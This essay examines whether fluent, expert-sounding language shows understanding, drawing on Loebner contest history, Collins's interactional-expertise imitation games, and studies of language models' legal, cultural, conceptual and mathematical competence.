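At the first Loebner contest in 1991, one of the human witnesses was Cynthia Clay, a writer who talked about Shakespeare. She had answered the advertisement for judges, and the organisers made her a witness when they discovered how much she knew. Shieber reports that three judges labelled her a computer, one of them because "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The count is uncertain, since Seibel, who interviewed her, gives it as two in *Turing Test, Etc* (1992), as does a message from the contest's organiser that Shieber quotes.

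Clay had done nothing very strange. She warned judges that it is bad luck to name *Macbeth* outside a production of it. When one of them asked about Lady Macbeth, she pointed out all the "s" sounds in the character's speeches, which make Lady Macbeth seem snakelike. Nearly everyone asked for Clay's favourite play, and she named a different one each time to amuse herself.

Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare misled the judges because they knew too little about computers and about how enthusiasts talk. None of them was an expert in computing, and according to Seibel, more than half of the people who applied to be judges took ELIZA for a human at their interviews, even though it was running on a laptop with no wires attached. People who thought so highly of programs had no reason to doubt that a computer could discuss the sound of Lady Macbeth's lines. A judge who had spent evenings with Shakespeare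 lovers would have found Clay ordinary, and one who knew the programs of 1991 would have seen that they could not have produced her remarks.

The judge was wrong in 1991 to take extensive knowledge of Shakespeare as a sign of a machine, because no program in the contest knew anything about him. A language model can now draw on more facts about the plays than most people know, so such knowledge has become a fair reason to suspect a machine. That suspicion would still be unjust to Clay, and to any other specialist who answers a question fully in a chat window.

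### Finding the author and finding the mistake

Almost all these judges had to decide who wrote a text, or which text they liked better. A surgeon reviewing a paper instead has to establish whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow, and a surgeon who identifies the author correctly 54% of the time may be excellent or hopeless at that. Ramos included only studies that measured how well people tell AI material from human work, so the 58% doesn't measure how many errors the professionals would have caught. Ramos also comments on the value of such tests, arguing that whether a method is reasonable and a result is true needs the same scrutiny whoever produced the text.

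Sometimes a factual mistake also reveals who wrote the answer. In one answer to the question about free will, the model wrote that Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* would appear next year, though it had come out in 2003. The model had probably picked up the phrasing from something Dennett wrote shortly before it was published. An expert who remembered the date could see both that the statement was false and that Dennett had not written it in 2022, and only one of the 25 experts chose this answer. The experts also gave 1.20 to an answer about animal suffering that compared treating chimpanzees well to treating a stone well, while lay judges gave it 2.18. This was the closest the experiment came to testing whether knowledge exposes bad content, and on these answers it did.

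A judge who can spot errors may still fail to identify the machine when it makes no mistake or the human does. Dennett's own reply about robots looked like an error to people who knew his work, and they wrongly concluded that a machine had written it. Chris Rudge was right that a law book in the Deloitte report was invented, and he would have been just as right if a careless consultant had made it up.

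A study of error detection would need a different design. Researchers would have to collect texts by people and by machines, establish which statements are false, and ask specialists and lay readers to mark the errors, without asking them who wrote each text. They could then see whether specialists find more errors and whether polished prose makes either group miss them. The Dennett ratings suggest that specialists would find more, at least where a text contradicts something they know well. The ratings don't show how large the advantage would be in medicine or law, where a false statement may look like a true one until someone checks it.

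## Can anyone talk like an expert without being one?

People can also talk well about work they cannot do. Sports commentators and science journalists do this for a living, and most of them are not bluffing. The sociologist Harry Collins had not studied physics since school, but he spent decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. Over lunch one day, he realized he was keeping up with their conversation. "They are never going to give me a job," he told Physics World, but an observer would have found it hard to tell that he was not a physicist.

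Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk like a field's practitioners without being able to do their work. Practitioners also have contributory expertise, the ability to do the work and add to it. Collins and his colleagues have spent years testing how much expertise an outsider can gain through talk alone. The same question applies to language models.

### Learning a field through conversation

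Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea that someone can talk like an expert without being one to a dispute about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that computers could not act intelligently because they have no bodies. Collins replied using Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a talking lion, which Wittgenstein had said people would not understand because its life is so unlike theirs. Collins thought that if a lion cub with a gift for language grew up among people, it could learn to talk about chairs as they do, even though its knees bend the wrong way for sitting. Such talk develops only in a community whose members sit on chairs, but an individual member can learn it without sitting.

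The cub would need to live with people because a field's language involves much more than vocabulary and grammar. Collins and Evans hold that it is full of tacit knowledge, which people use but can't spell out. For example, a physicist knows which journals to ignore but may struggle to give a rule for it. Newcomers pick up this knowledge by talking with practitioners for years, and their command of the language will fade if they stop.

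Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that a person who has learned only the language of a field can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. Their first evidence was the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. They admit this is weak support, since Sacks was writing about her for another purpose.

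An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish illustrates the standard he has in mind. Barish directed LIGO, an American project that was building gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Collins told him that a dissenting scientist worried that unknown sources of noise might spoil the results. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more light inside the detector. It had not, although the large detectors would need it, so Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, though he considered such noise a technical nuisance and not a fundamental problem.

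In a note on the transcript, Collins challenged readers who had followed Barish's reasoning to work out what to say next before reading on. Far fewer people could find the gap in the explanation than could follow it. Collins could not have built a detector, but to find the gap he had to apply what he knew about detectors to a claim he was hearing in the middle of an argument. ELIZA did not do anything like this. So interactional expertise, at least at this level, includes a good deal of understanding.

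### Physics, colours and musical notes

The Cardiff researchers test interactional expertise with a version of the imitation game with only human players. The judge and one witness belong to a group, and the other witness pretends to. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports such games on gravitational waves, colour-blindness and perfect pitch.

In the physics game, gravitational-wave physicists compared Collins's answers to technical questions with those of a real physicist and could not tell which were his. He had spent nearly a decade in the field. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the organisers had removed several ways to catch him. They banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked about personal matters such as who had supervised his doctorate. They also edited the answers to hide obvious differences of style, so the judges had to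 concentrate on the substance.

The ban on personal questions seems fair, because such questions would have revealed Collins's biography but nothing about his grasp of physics. The ban on mathematics is a more serious problem. According to Cardiff University's *Publications*, Collins has argued that physicists need less mathematics than people think, based partly on asking some of them how much mathematical understanding they had used when they last read a paper. But a physicist who skips the equations can usually go back to them, and the judges had no way to find out whether Collins could.

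In the other two games, colour-blind people passed as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch, the ability to recognise a musical note by ear, could not pass as people who have it. Both groups lacked a form of perception, and the researchers attribute the difference to what each had heard. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, but people without perfect pitch seldom hear it discussed by those who have it, because so few do.

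This fits the theory well, but blindness is a harder test, because most colour-blind people see some colours and may have drawn on their own experience as well as on other people's talk.

### Crossing the road

Collins and Evans began testing blind people in 2007. They doubted their hypothesis and hoped to find where it failed. In some games, a blind judge questioned a blind witness and a sighted person pretending to be blind. In others, a sighted judge questioned a sighted witness and a blind person pretending to see. The blind pretenders did better than the sighted ones in results published in 2014.

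The explanation is again that blind people grow up among sighted relatives, teachers and friends, who constantly mention what they see. Most sighted people rarely talk with a blind person, and closing their eyes does not make up for that lack of conversation.

In *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), people described how they would cross a road at traffic lights. A sighted person pretending to be blind described listening for traffic and the beeping of the crossing signal, and feeling for the road markings with a cane, which is roughly what anyone might imagine. A blind speaker described waiting until the cars in the nearest lane were going straight ahead, because they would then shield a pedestrian from cars turning left. When pretending to be sighted, the same speaker mentioned making eye contact with a driver who was about to turn right, a convincing detail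 that any blind person could have learned from conversation.

Eight blind and eight sighted people each described the crossing twice, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. Judges then assessed the 32 descriptions one at a time. The judges were blind people, sighted people who had little contact with blind people, and sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. For half of the descriptions, they had to say whether the speaker was blind or pretending to be, and for the other half, whether the speaker was sighted or pretending to be. The table gives the judges' sensitivity (d′) and the percentage that an unbiased judge with that sensitivity would have got right.

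| Judges | Is this speaker really blind? | Is this speaker really sighted? |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| 39 sighted specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

The result supports only half of what Collins and Evans had found. Blind judges caught the sighted pretenders, as expected. Sighted judges should have been unable to catch the blind pretenders, but they caught them clearly more often than chance. The blind judges did score higher than the sighted judges (0.94 against 0.67), as the earlier finding would predict, though the margins of error overlap. The blind judges may also have had an easier task, because truthful descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations only 184, while the descriptions the sighted judges read were all fairly short.

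Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been right that bodies matter, and that people who have never seen cannot fully describe what it is like to cross a road by sight. This explanation doesn't fit their speakers very well, since five of the eight blind ones could at least see a hand moving. Judges might instead have recognized some of them by differences related to age, since the blind speakers were 47 on average and the sighted ones, mostly students, were 27. The study doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it leaves it with less support than the 2014 results gave it.

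### A pass depends on the judge too

The blind pretenders' descriptions fooled blind judges, whose score of 0.24 does not differ significantly from chance, but they did not fool sighted judges. Both groups judged the same descriptions, so the difference must lie in the judges. Only the sighted judges knew from experience how people who can see cross a road.

Sociologists who run imitation games treat a pass as depending on the judge as well as the imitator. *Cultural Competence in Context* describes the outcome as a contest between the imitator's fluency and the judge's ability to apply the criteria by which members of a group recognise one another, with the imitator passing if the fluency is greater. To say that someone "can pass as a physicist" is therefore incomplete unless one adds who was judging. The Dennett experiment fits this account, since the model's answers did far better with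 lay judges than with people who had read Dennett's books.

A group has insiders' criteria for judges to apply only if its members regularly talk to one another about what they do. If they share a label but rarely talk, a machine might easily pass as one of them, but this would not be much of an achievement.

The account helps researchers interpret results but predicts them poorly. Nobody has a common scale for an imitator's fluency and the strictness of a judge's criteria, so researchers usually learn which was greater from the verdict. The account led researchers to expect the model to fail the Finnish test. When it passed, they concluded that the result also depends on what judges believe machines can do. That conclusion is sensible, but it gives the account another way to explain any result.

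### ChatGPT among the climbers

The same method can show which parts of a group's talk a model has mastered. In a pilot study, *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), rock climbers questioned another climber and ChatGPT-4, which was posing as a climber. They could ask anything they thought would expose the machine. ChatGPT-4 passed in several areas of conversation but failed when they asked about experience, especially bodily experience.

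Segersven and Mannila, in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, add that the model reproduced climbing jargon and facts convincingly but was weak on fear and the discipline of training. Climbers write about equipment and techniques in guidebooks and forums, so a model can learn those from text. They also write about fear, but perhaps less often or less precisely than they talk about it to each other.

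Segersven and Mannila also describe a game with professional programmers in which the judge asked what the witnesses do when they are stuck. The model gave a sensible list of steps, which were to understand the problem, read the error messages, break the task into parts, look for help and, if necessary, ask colleagues. The human said that it depended on the problem, and that when really stuck they would ask a colleague who probably knew about the topic. The judge picked the human, partly because problems do differ and partly because the other answer read like a list. Only the first reason comes from knowing programming, so a correct verdict doesn't always mean that an insider found a gap in the model's knowledge.

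The climbing study was a pilot that used a model now several generations old, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Other results also make it doubtful that questions about bodily experience will remain a reliable test. Questions about human experience were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, and Finnish judges who looked for signs of a body and senses were right no more often than they were wrong, though they did so in only 14 exchanges. Climbers may be better at judging answers about fear on a rock face than students are at judging answers about feelings in general.

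It is also unclear whether ChatGPT-4 failed because it has no body or because it had never spent time with climbers. If Collins and Evans are right, a person who had listened to climbers for ten years without climbing could answer the questions about fear. Including such a person in the game would help separate the two explanations. If the listener passed, the model's lack of a body would not be enough to explain its failure.

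### Does fluent insider talk count as understanding?

Collins's research seems to offer a simple argument for crediting language models with understanding. Collins and Evans say that people can understand a practice through language alone, well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's. They mean understanding "as tested in conversation", which a model can also demonstrate. If passing a demanding game is evidence that Collins understands, it should also be evidence that a model does. *Cultural Competence in Context* similarly argues that people who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent interaction takes.

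The opposing argument is that a model has read what a community wrote without ever taking part in that community. It has read physicists' work, for example, but no physicist has corrected it over lunch. Collins himself is on this side. In BCS's interview *Artifictional Intelligence*, he argued that human intelligence is collective and that builders of AI go wrong when they try to reproduce a single brain. He thinks the main obstacle is that machines do not belong to human groups, whereas Dreyfus thought it was that they lack bodies.

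Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that researchers learn whom to take seriously mostly from conversations in small groups. Models learn from text and cannot join these conversations. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who rejected the standard way of building detectors. One replied, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they all ignored the paper because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and it resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Yet physicists did consider an equally surprising claim by Joe Weber, who had earned their respect. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might reach similar judgements from patterns in published text, but they doubt that such patterns would leave room for the rare outsider who is right.

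*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that was given ten fringe papers on the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists measure but cannot yet explain, and told to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists marked its answers out of ten. When asked whether the constant can be derived from the best way of packing objects together, this version explained fluently that it can, and both physicists gave it 0. Ordinary ChatGPT said there was no theoretical basis for this and got 7 and 8.

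The experiment shows that fluent answers can be badly wrong. Collins (2024) had already observed this of ChatGPT's fabrications in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. The experiment is less useful for judging what models understand, because the researchers had instructed this one to trust bad sources. The physicists mostly approved of the answers from the ordinary version, which had learned its physics without spending time among physicists.

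In a harder test, the same team told a number of models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses closing in on a neutron star of 10, and asked for a paper about it. Only one or two responses included the objection that neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None mentioned that LIGO could not detect such a heavy system because the frequency of its gravitational waves would be too low. Collins, who wrote the question, would presumably have noticed both problems. But the prompt presented the detection as fact and asked for a write-up, so some models may have been able to identify the errors but followed the instructions instead. Giving junior physicists the same prompt would show how much of the failure is specific to machines.

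### Puzzles that nobody has written about

Collins and Thorne also tried a question that they expected to be missing from the written record. They adapted the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three boxes. One box holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times out of three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models they asked recommended the swap, and none of their answers mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers they analysed raised that possibility.

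They conclude that models repeat solutions people have already written down, and that "the intelligence is in the humans". They expect later models to get this puzzle right, but only because people will have discussed it or developers will have added the answer. *More problems of large language models* (2026) likewise sorts models' failures into 13 kinds and attributes them mainly to the sources of the models' information.

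One of Collins and Thorne's own examples counts against this conclusion. Collins had earlier invented a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would presumably tell the contestant where they are. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which they call a puzzle. Its success is easier to explain if the model could work out something that nobody had written. The form of their argument is also a problem, because if a failure shows that a model lacks understanding and a later success shows only that somebody published the answer, no result could count in the model's favour. In a fairer test, researchers would agree what a success would mean before putting many unpublished puzzles to current models.

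How a speaker learned a subject suggests where to look for gaps in their knowledge, though it does not settle what they can do with it. When a person passes after ten years among physicists, a judge can reasonably assume that they also know plenty that nobody asked about. If a model gives the same answers, the judge has less reason to assume it knows unwritten things, such as this month's gossip about a doubtful result, but perhaps more reason to assume it knows the published literature. Collins and Thorne do not claim to know whether models understand. They call them "at worst, astonishingly convincing zombies", and say they are not inclined to explore whether there is more to it.

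They can imagine a model that sits in on physicists' conversations for years, as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, the training physicists complete before they specialise, which helps them judge a strange paper. Collins says he lacks this too, although he has now passed two imitation games as a gravitational-wave physicist.

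## Can a language model write well about what it does not grasp?

Researchers told ChatGPT to trust fringe papers, and it then wrote fluently but wrongly about the fine-structure constant. Models can write well about things they have not grasped even when nobody has misled them. To find out how often this happens, examiners who know the subject have to mark language and content separately, or check whether a model can use a concept it has just explained.

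### Why form is easier to learn than content

In pretraining, a model practices grammar and style on every sentence, but it practices Polish procurement law only on documents about that law. False sentences about the law follow the same grammar as true ones, so improving at grammar makes the model better at writing both. It learns to prefer the true sentence only if its training text or later feedback shows which one is true.

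In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish "formal linguistic competence", which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from "functional linguistic competence", which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. A speaker with formal competence says "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" because the verb must agree with "dogs", not the nearer "bedroom". Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a story and working out what other people have in mind.

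Models learn even rare grammatical constructions. Phrases like "surprising though I know it may be" occurred only 58 times in one collection of 7 billion sentences, yet models show some sensitivity to when such phrases are grammatical. They can presumably work this out from more common sentences with a similar structure, but those sentences don't help with an arbitrary fact such as a birthday.

A language model can handle a sentence's form without grasping its content. Early models handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" well, but they could have difficulty drawing inferences from sentences like it, such as concluding that the semantics is better when told that the syntax is.

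Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction on evidence from the human brain. The brain areas that respond when people read or produce sentences do not respond when the same people do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. Some people lose nearly all their language after a stroke but can still play chess. This shows that language and reasoning are separable in people, but they may not be separate in a neural network, which nobody designed to resemble a brain in this respect.

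They describe the familiar mistake of taking good language for good thinking, and the opposite mistake of assuming that a system that reasons badly must also be a poor model of language.

Mahowald and colleagues accept that a model can learn a good deal about the world by predicting text, because people put much of what they know into words, but they leave open how far this can go. Whether text alone can give words their meaning is a further dispute. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of 2023 and early 2024 to be close to human level in English grammar but patchy in reasoning and knowledge, though their description of the reasoning is now out of date.

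### A judgment that looked right

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes about government contracts. Lawyers who want to join it must pass a test of 50 multiple-choice questions and then write a judgment on an invented case in two hours. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models for the 2025 examination after the human candidates had finished: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. The models could search a collection of laws and past rulings, which the human candidates could not. The researchers submitted the output uncorrected, and the real examiners marked it.

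The examiners gave up to 10 points for language and up to 90 for substance, and candidates needed 50 in total to pass. The last column shows the total GPT-4o gave when the researchers asked it to mark the same judgments.

| Model | Language (of 10) | Substance (of 90) | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 30 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7 | 23 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 3 | 5 | 8 | 85 |

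All three scored 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that did not exist, or real ones that did not apply. The examiners found that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not in the case and discussed it using unrelated rulings. Even its 30 points for substance partly reflect form, because 18 of them were for including the required parts of a judgment, such as a ruling and a justification. It earned only 12 of the other 70 points.

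Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's text was almost indistinguishable from a professional's and at first seemed legally sound to the examiners. One said that it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The examiners still took off points for imprecise legal terms and for reasoning that was hard to follow. Bielik's judgment was so terse that they could not understand it, so the contrast between good style and bad law applies only to the two larger models.

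GPT-4o, in contrast, gave all three judgments 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, although the researchers had given it the correct legal analysis. It scored Bielik's judgment almost as highly overall as the others. So a model can misjudge substance much as a lay reader might.

This case shows that a text can fail badly on substance and still strike experienced lawyers as sound at first glance. But each model wrote only one judgment, on a single case in a specialised branch of Polish law, so the results can't show how often models fail at law in general. All three models are also now old.

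### Good Igbo, wrong customs

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) worked with native speakers and a linguist to write 296 questions about Igbo life. One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. Each question had a multiple-choice version and an open version, which the models had to answer in two to four sentences. The models answered in both English and Igbo.

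A native-speaking linguist scored the open answers to 59 of the questions. Seven of the eight models averaged 1.49 out of 2 for language and 0.05 for cultural accuracy. The eighth, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 1.99 for language and 0.53 for accuracy. The language averages include the answers in English, which most models write well. The two smallest models could hardly write Igbo.

For most of the models, cultural accuracy was about as low in English as in Igbo. They made mistakes about the kola nut because they lacked the knowledge in both languages, not because their Igbo was poor.

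The same models did very well when they only had to choose an answer. On those 59 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time, but only 2.3% of the explanations it wrote were fully correct. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 97% and 26%. Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests reward models for matching patterns. That seems right for at least some questions. For a proverb on sharing, one wrong option says that everyone must receive equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", and a reader who knew nothing about the Igbo might also reject it.

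The scores for the open answers may make the models look worse than they are. One person did all the scoring, with instructions to give the lower score when in doubt. This rater also gave every answer the same score for accuracy and depth, which were meant to be separate, so a correct but thin answer may have lost points for accuracy. If other Igbo speakers answered the same questions, their scores would help show how strict the marking was. But a kinder rater would probably not have changed the basic result, because small adjustments can't turn a score of 0.05 into a good one. The models were also weak or old by the standards of late 2026.

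### Why a short exam works for people

Examiners judge whether a student understands a subject by asking a handful of questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this usually works for students and why it may not work for a language model.

An examiner cannot test every use of a concept such as the haiku, because someone could define it, write one about any subject or sort any number of poems into haikus and others. But people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A person who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will give the wrong definition and also write the wrong kind of poem, so an examiner can detect the whole misunderstanding with one question about the definition.

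In the notation of Mancoridis and colleagues, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each text it treats as valid and 0 to each text it treats as invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people hold, including the mistaken ones. A keystone S is a smallest set of texts for which the following is true:

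if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have the correct interpretation, because any of the mistakes people make would lead to at least one wrong answer.

The rule covers only interpretations in F_h. If models can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person does, their interpretation lies outside F_h, and a perfect score on the keystone doesn't show that they interpret other texts correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" when it agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but not on every other text. Each text it gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed a Russian empress.

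Suppose people get haikus wrong in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and some think any three lines make a haiku. The table shows how both groups and a model with potemkin understanding would answer.

| Who answers | Gives 5-7-5 as the definition | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Rejects a 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who understands | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone who thinks it is 5-8-5 | no | no | no |
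| Someone who accepts any three lines | no | yes | no |
| A model with potemkin understanding | yes | yes | no |

Among people, the definition alone identifies the one who understands. Once the model is included, it no longer does.

The best-known example in the paper concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when it had to apply it, it produced a word that did not rhyme with the line it had to match. When asked whether the two words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not. The explanation is the keystone, and the failed rhyme is the potemkin. A person who can explain the scheme and hear that two words don't rhyme would not normally offer them as a solution.

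### Measuring the gap

To see how common such cases are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They asked each model to define a concept. If the definition was right, they gave the model tasks that required using the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong.

For yes-or-no questions, the potemkin rate is double this share, because guessing would already get half the answers right. A model that misjudges 3 examples out of 10 has a potemkin rate of 0.6, and one that guesses has a rate of 1. The rate for these questions therefore looks worse than the actual share of errors.

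| Task after a correct definition | Average potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Change an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, so they were clearly better at explaining the concepts than at using them. They also did clearly better than guessing, so they had a partial grasp of many of them.

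Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether the models were consistent. Each model wrote an example that did or did not fit a concept and later judged, in a separate conversation, whether the example fitted. A score of 0 means its judgments always matched its examples, and 1 means they matched half the time, as expected by chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so about a third of its judgments contradicted its own examples. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, scored 0.03.

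An automatic version of the test used questions from a standard benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and mark its own answers. In one case, Claude considered how two people were related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then rejected that answer when marking it. The researchers count such a conflict as a failure whether the answer or the marking is wrong. The models' rate was 0.62, which corresponds to conflicts in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. But the test began with a correct answer to a single benchmark question, which a person could also have got right by guessing.

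### Would people pass?

The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that a definition alone is too weak a test, since a student may recite the quadratic formula without being able to apply it. They simulated longer exams, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass. This improved the models' later performance only modestly. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 95% of the time on each question would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

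They also consider whether the tasks were simply too hard. They answer with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These examples are persuasive for the rhymes, but they don't replace giving people the same tasks and counting their errors. Some of the tasks look difficult. One type requires a three-by-three table of payoffs in a game, with no number repeated and a set number of outcomes that satisfy a technical condition. Many people who understand the condition would probably get the table wrong on the first attempt. In the psychology tasks, the right answer was whatever at least two of three psychologists thought about a Reddit post, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the third.

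*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compared people and models on short questions about everyday situations, gives mixed support to the assumption about how people err. People who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, so their errors were not all lapses of attention. This fits the claim that human mistakes have a structure. But people and models made some of the same mistakes, which makes it less likely that models' misunderstandings are entirely foreign to people.

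The rhyming failure has another possible explanation. GPT-4o can't go back and change a line it has just finished, so it may miss a rhyme as someone improvising aloud would, and notice only afterwards. If this explained all the failures, models that can draft an answer privately should do much better. DeepSeek-R1, the only such model in the main test, rarely contradicted itself, but it was no better than average at writing examples and worse at changing them. Some of the failures therefore seem to come from a poor grasp of the concepts, and not just from having to answer at once.

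The potemkin rates were measured on models from 2024 and early 2025. They are strong evidence that a good definition from those models was a poor guide to whether they could use the concept, but they do not show the rate for the models of late 2026.

### A proof that nobody could copy

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it while working with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and not as an ordinary paper in English.

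The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The first step was to settle whether the statement in Lean expressed the Riemann hypothesis, since a valid proof of the wrong statement would be of little use. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

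A model could not have produced this result by imitating the style of a mathematician. An invented article of Polish law can get past a reader who doesn't look it up, but Lean rejects a proof if a single step doesn't follow. There was also no proof to copy. Collins and Thorne explain models' successes by saying that people had already written the solutions down, which can account for the known mathematics the proof uses but not for the proof itself.

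Because Alpöge took part in the work, the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. But he could not have written the proof himself, since Williams estimates that it is longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. Claude must have used the relevant concepts correctly an enormous number of times in new arguments.

A program with a proof checker may be able to find a short proof without any grasp of the mathematics, by trying steps until the checker accepts some. A long proof involves far too many possible steps to try blindly, so a system that finds one has to pick out the promising steps, and a system that can do this has a grasp of the mathematics. Whether it also understands in some deeper sense is a philosophical question that checking its proofs can't settle.

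Unlike GPT-4.1's judgment, which looked professional but was legally worthless, the proof is correct at every step, though it contains nothing that would appeal to a lay reader.

Mathematics may also suit models unusually well because they can get automatic feedback, during training or while they work, on whether an argument is valid. No program can give them such feedback on statements about kola nuts. If that is why models do so well in mathematics, we can infer less from the result about subjects where only a knowledgeable person can spot a mistake.

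### Easy questions, many times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reliably answer simple questions. Its 544 questions need no special knowledge, and include tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture or reordering a string of letters. They form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names or details but need the same skill.

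The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on every one of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

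Some fall was inevitable. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are scattered at random, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row is

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

or 61%. The best models did considerably better than this because their errors were not random. They got some particular questions wrong again and again and were almost always right about the others.

The figure of 86% therefore doesn't mean that these models failed to understand 14% of the tasks. A model that lacked a skill should have failed the other questions in the same family too. But in most families where one of the 12 best models made any mistake, it made mistakes on only one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. The model seems to have the concept but sometimes fails to apply it, which is still a problem for a user who depends on the answer.

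People made mistakes too, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try without a calculator. This score can't be compared directly with the models' scores. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved, which raised the human score, and that some earlier model had got wrong, which probably lowered the models' scores. Also, nobody tested people for consistency over 16 answers.

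The human errors are relevant to the potemkin argument because a wrong answer on a simple task doesn't always show that a person has misunderstood the concept, and the same should be true of a model. Before the researchers removed the harder questions, three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. On another question, three out of four added or missed a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, though they surely knew what a capital letter was.

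But models and people found different things difficult. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures was easy for people but among the models' worst tasks. This supports one important point made by Mancoridis and colleagues, that an exam designed to catch human weaknesses may miss a model's, and that a person's success at hard questions is better evidence of success at easy ones than a model's is.

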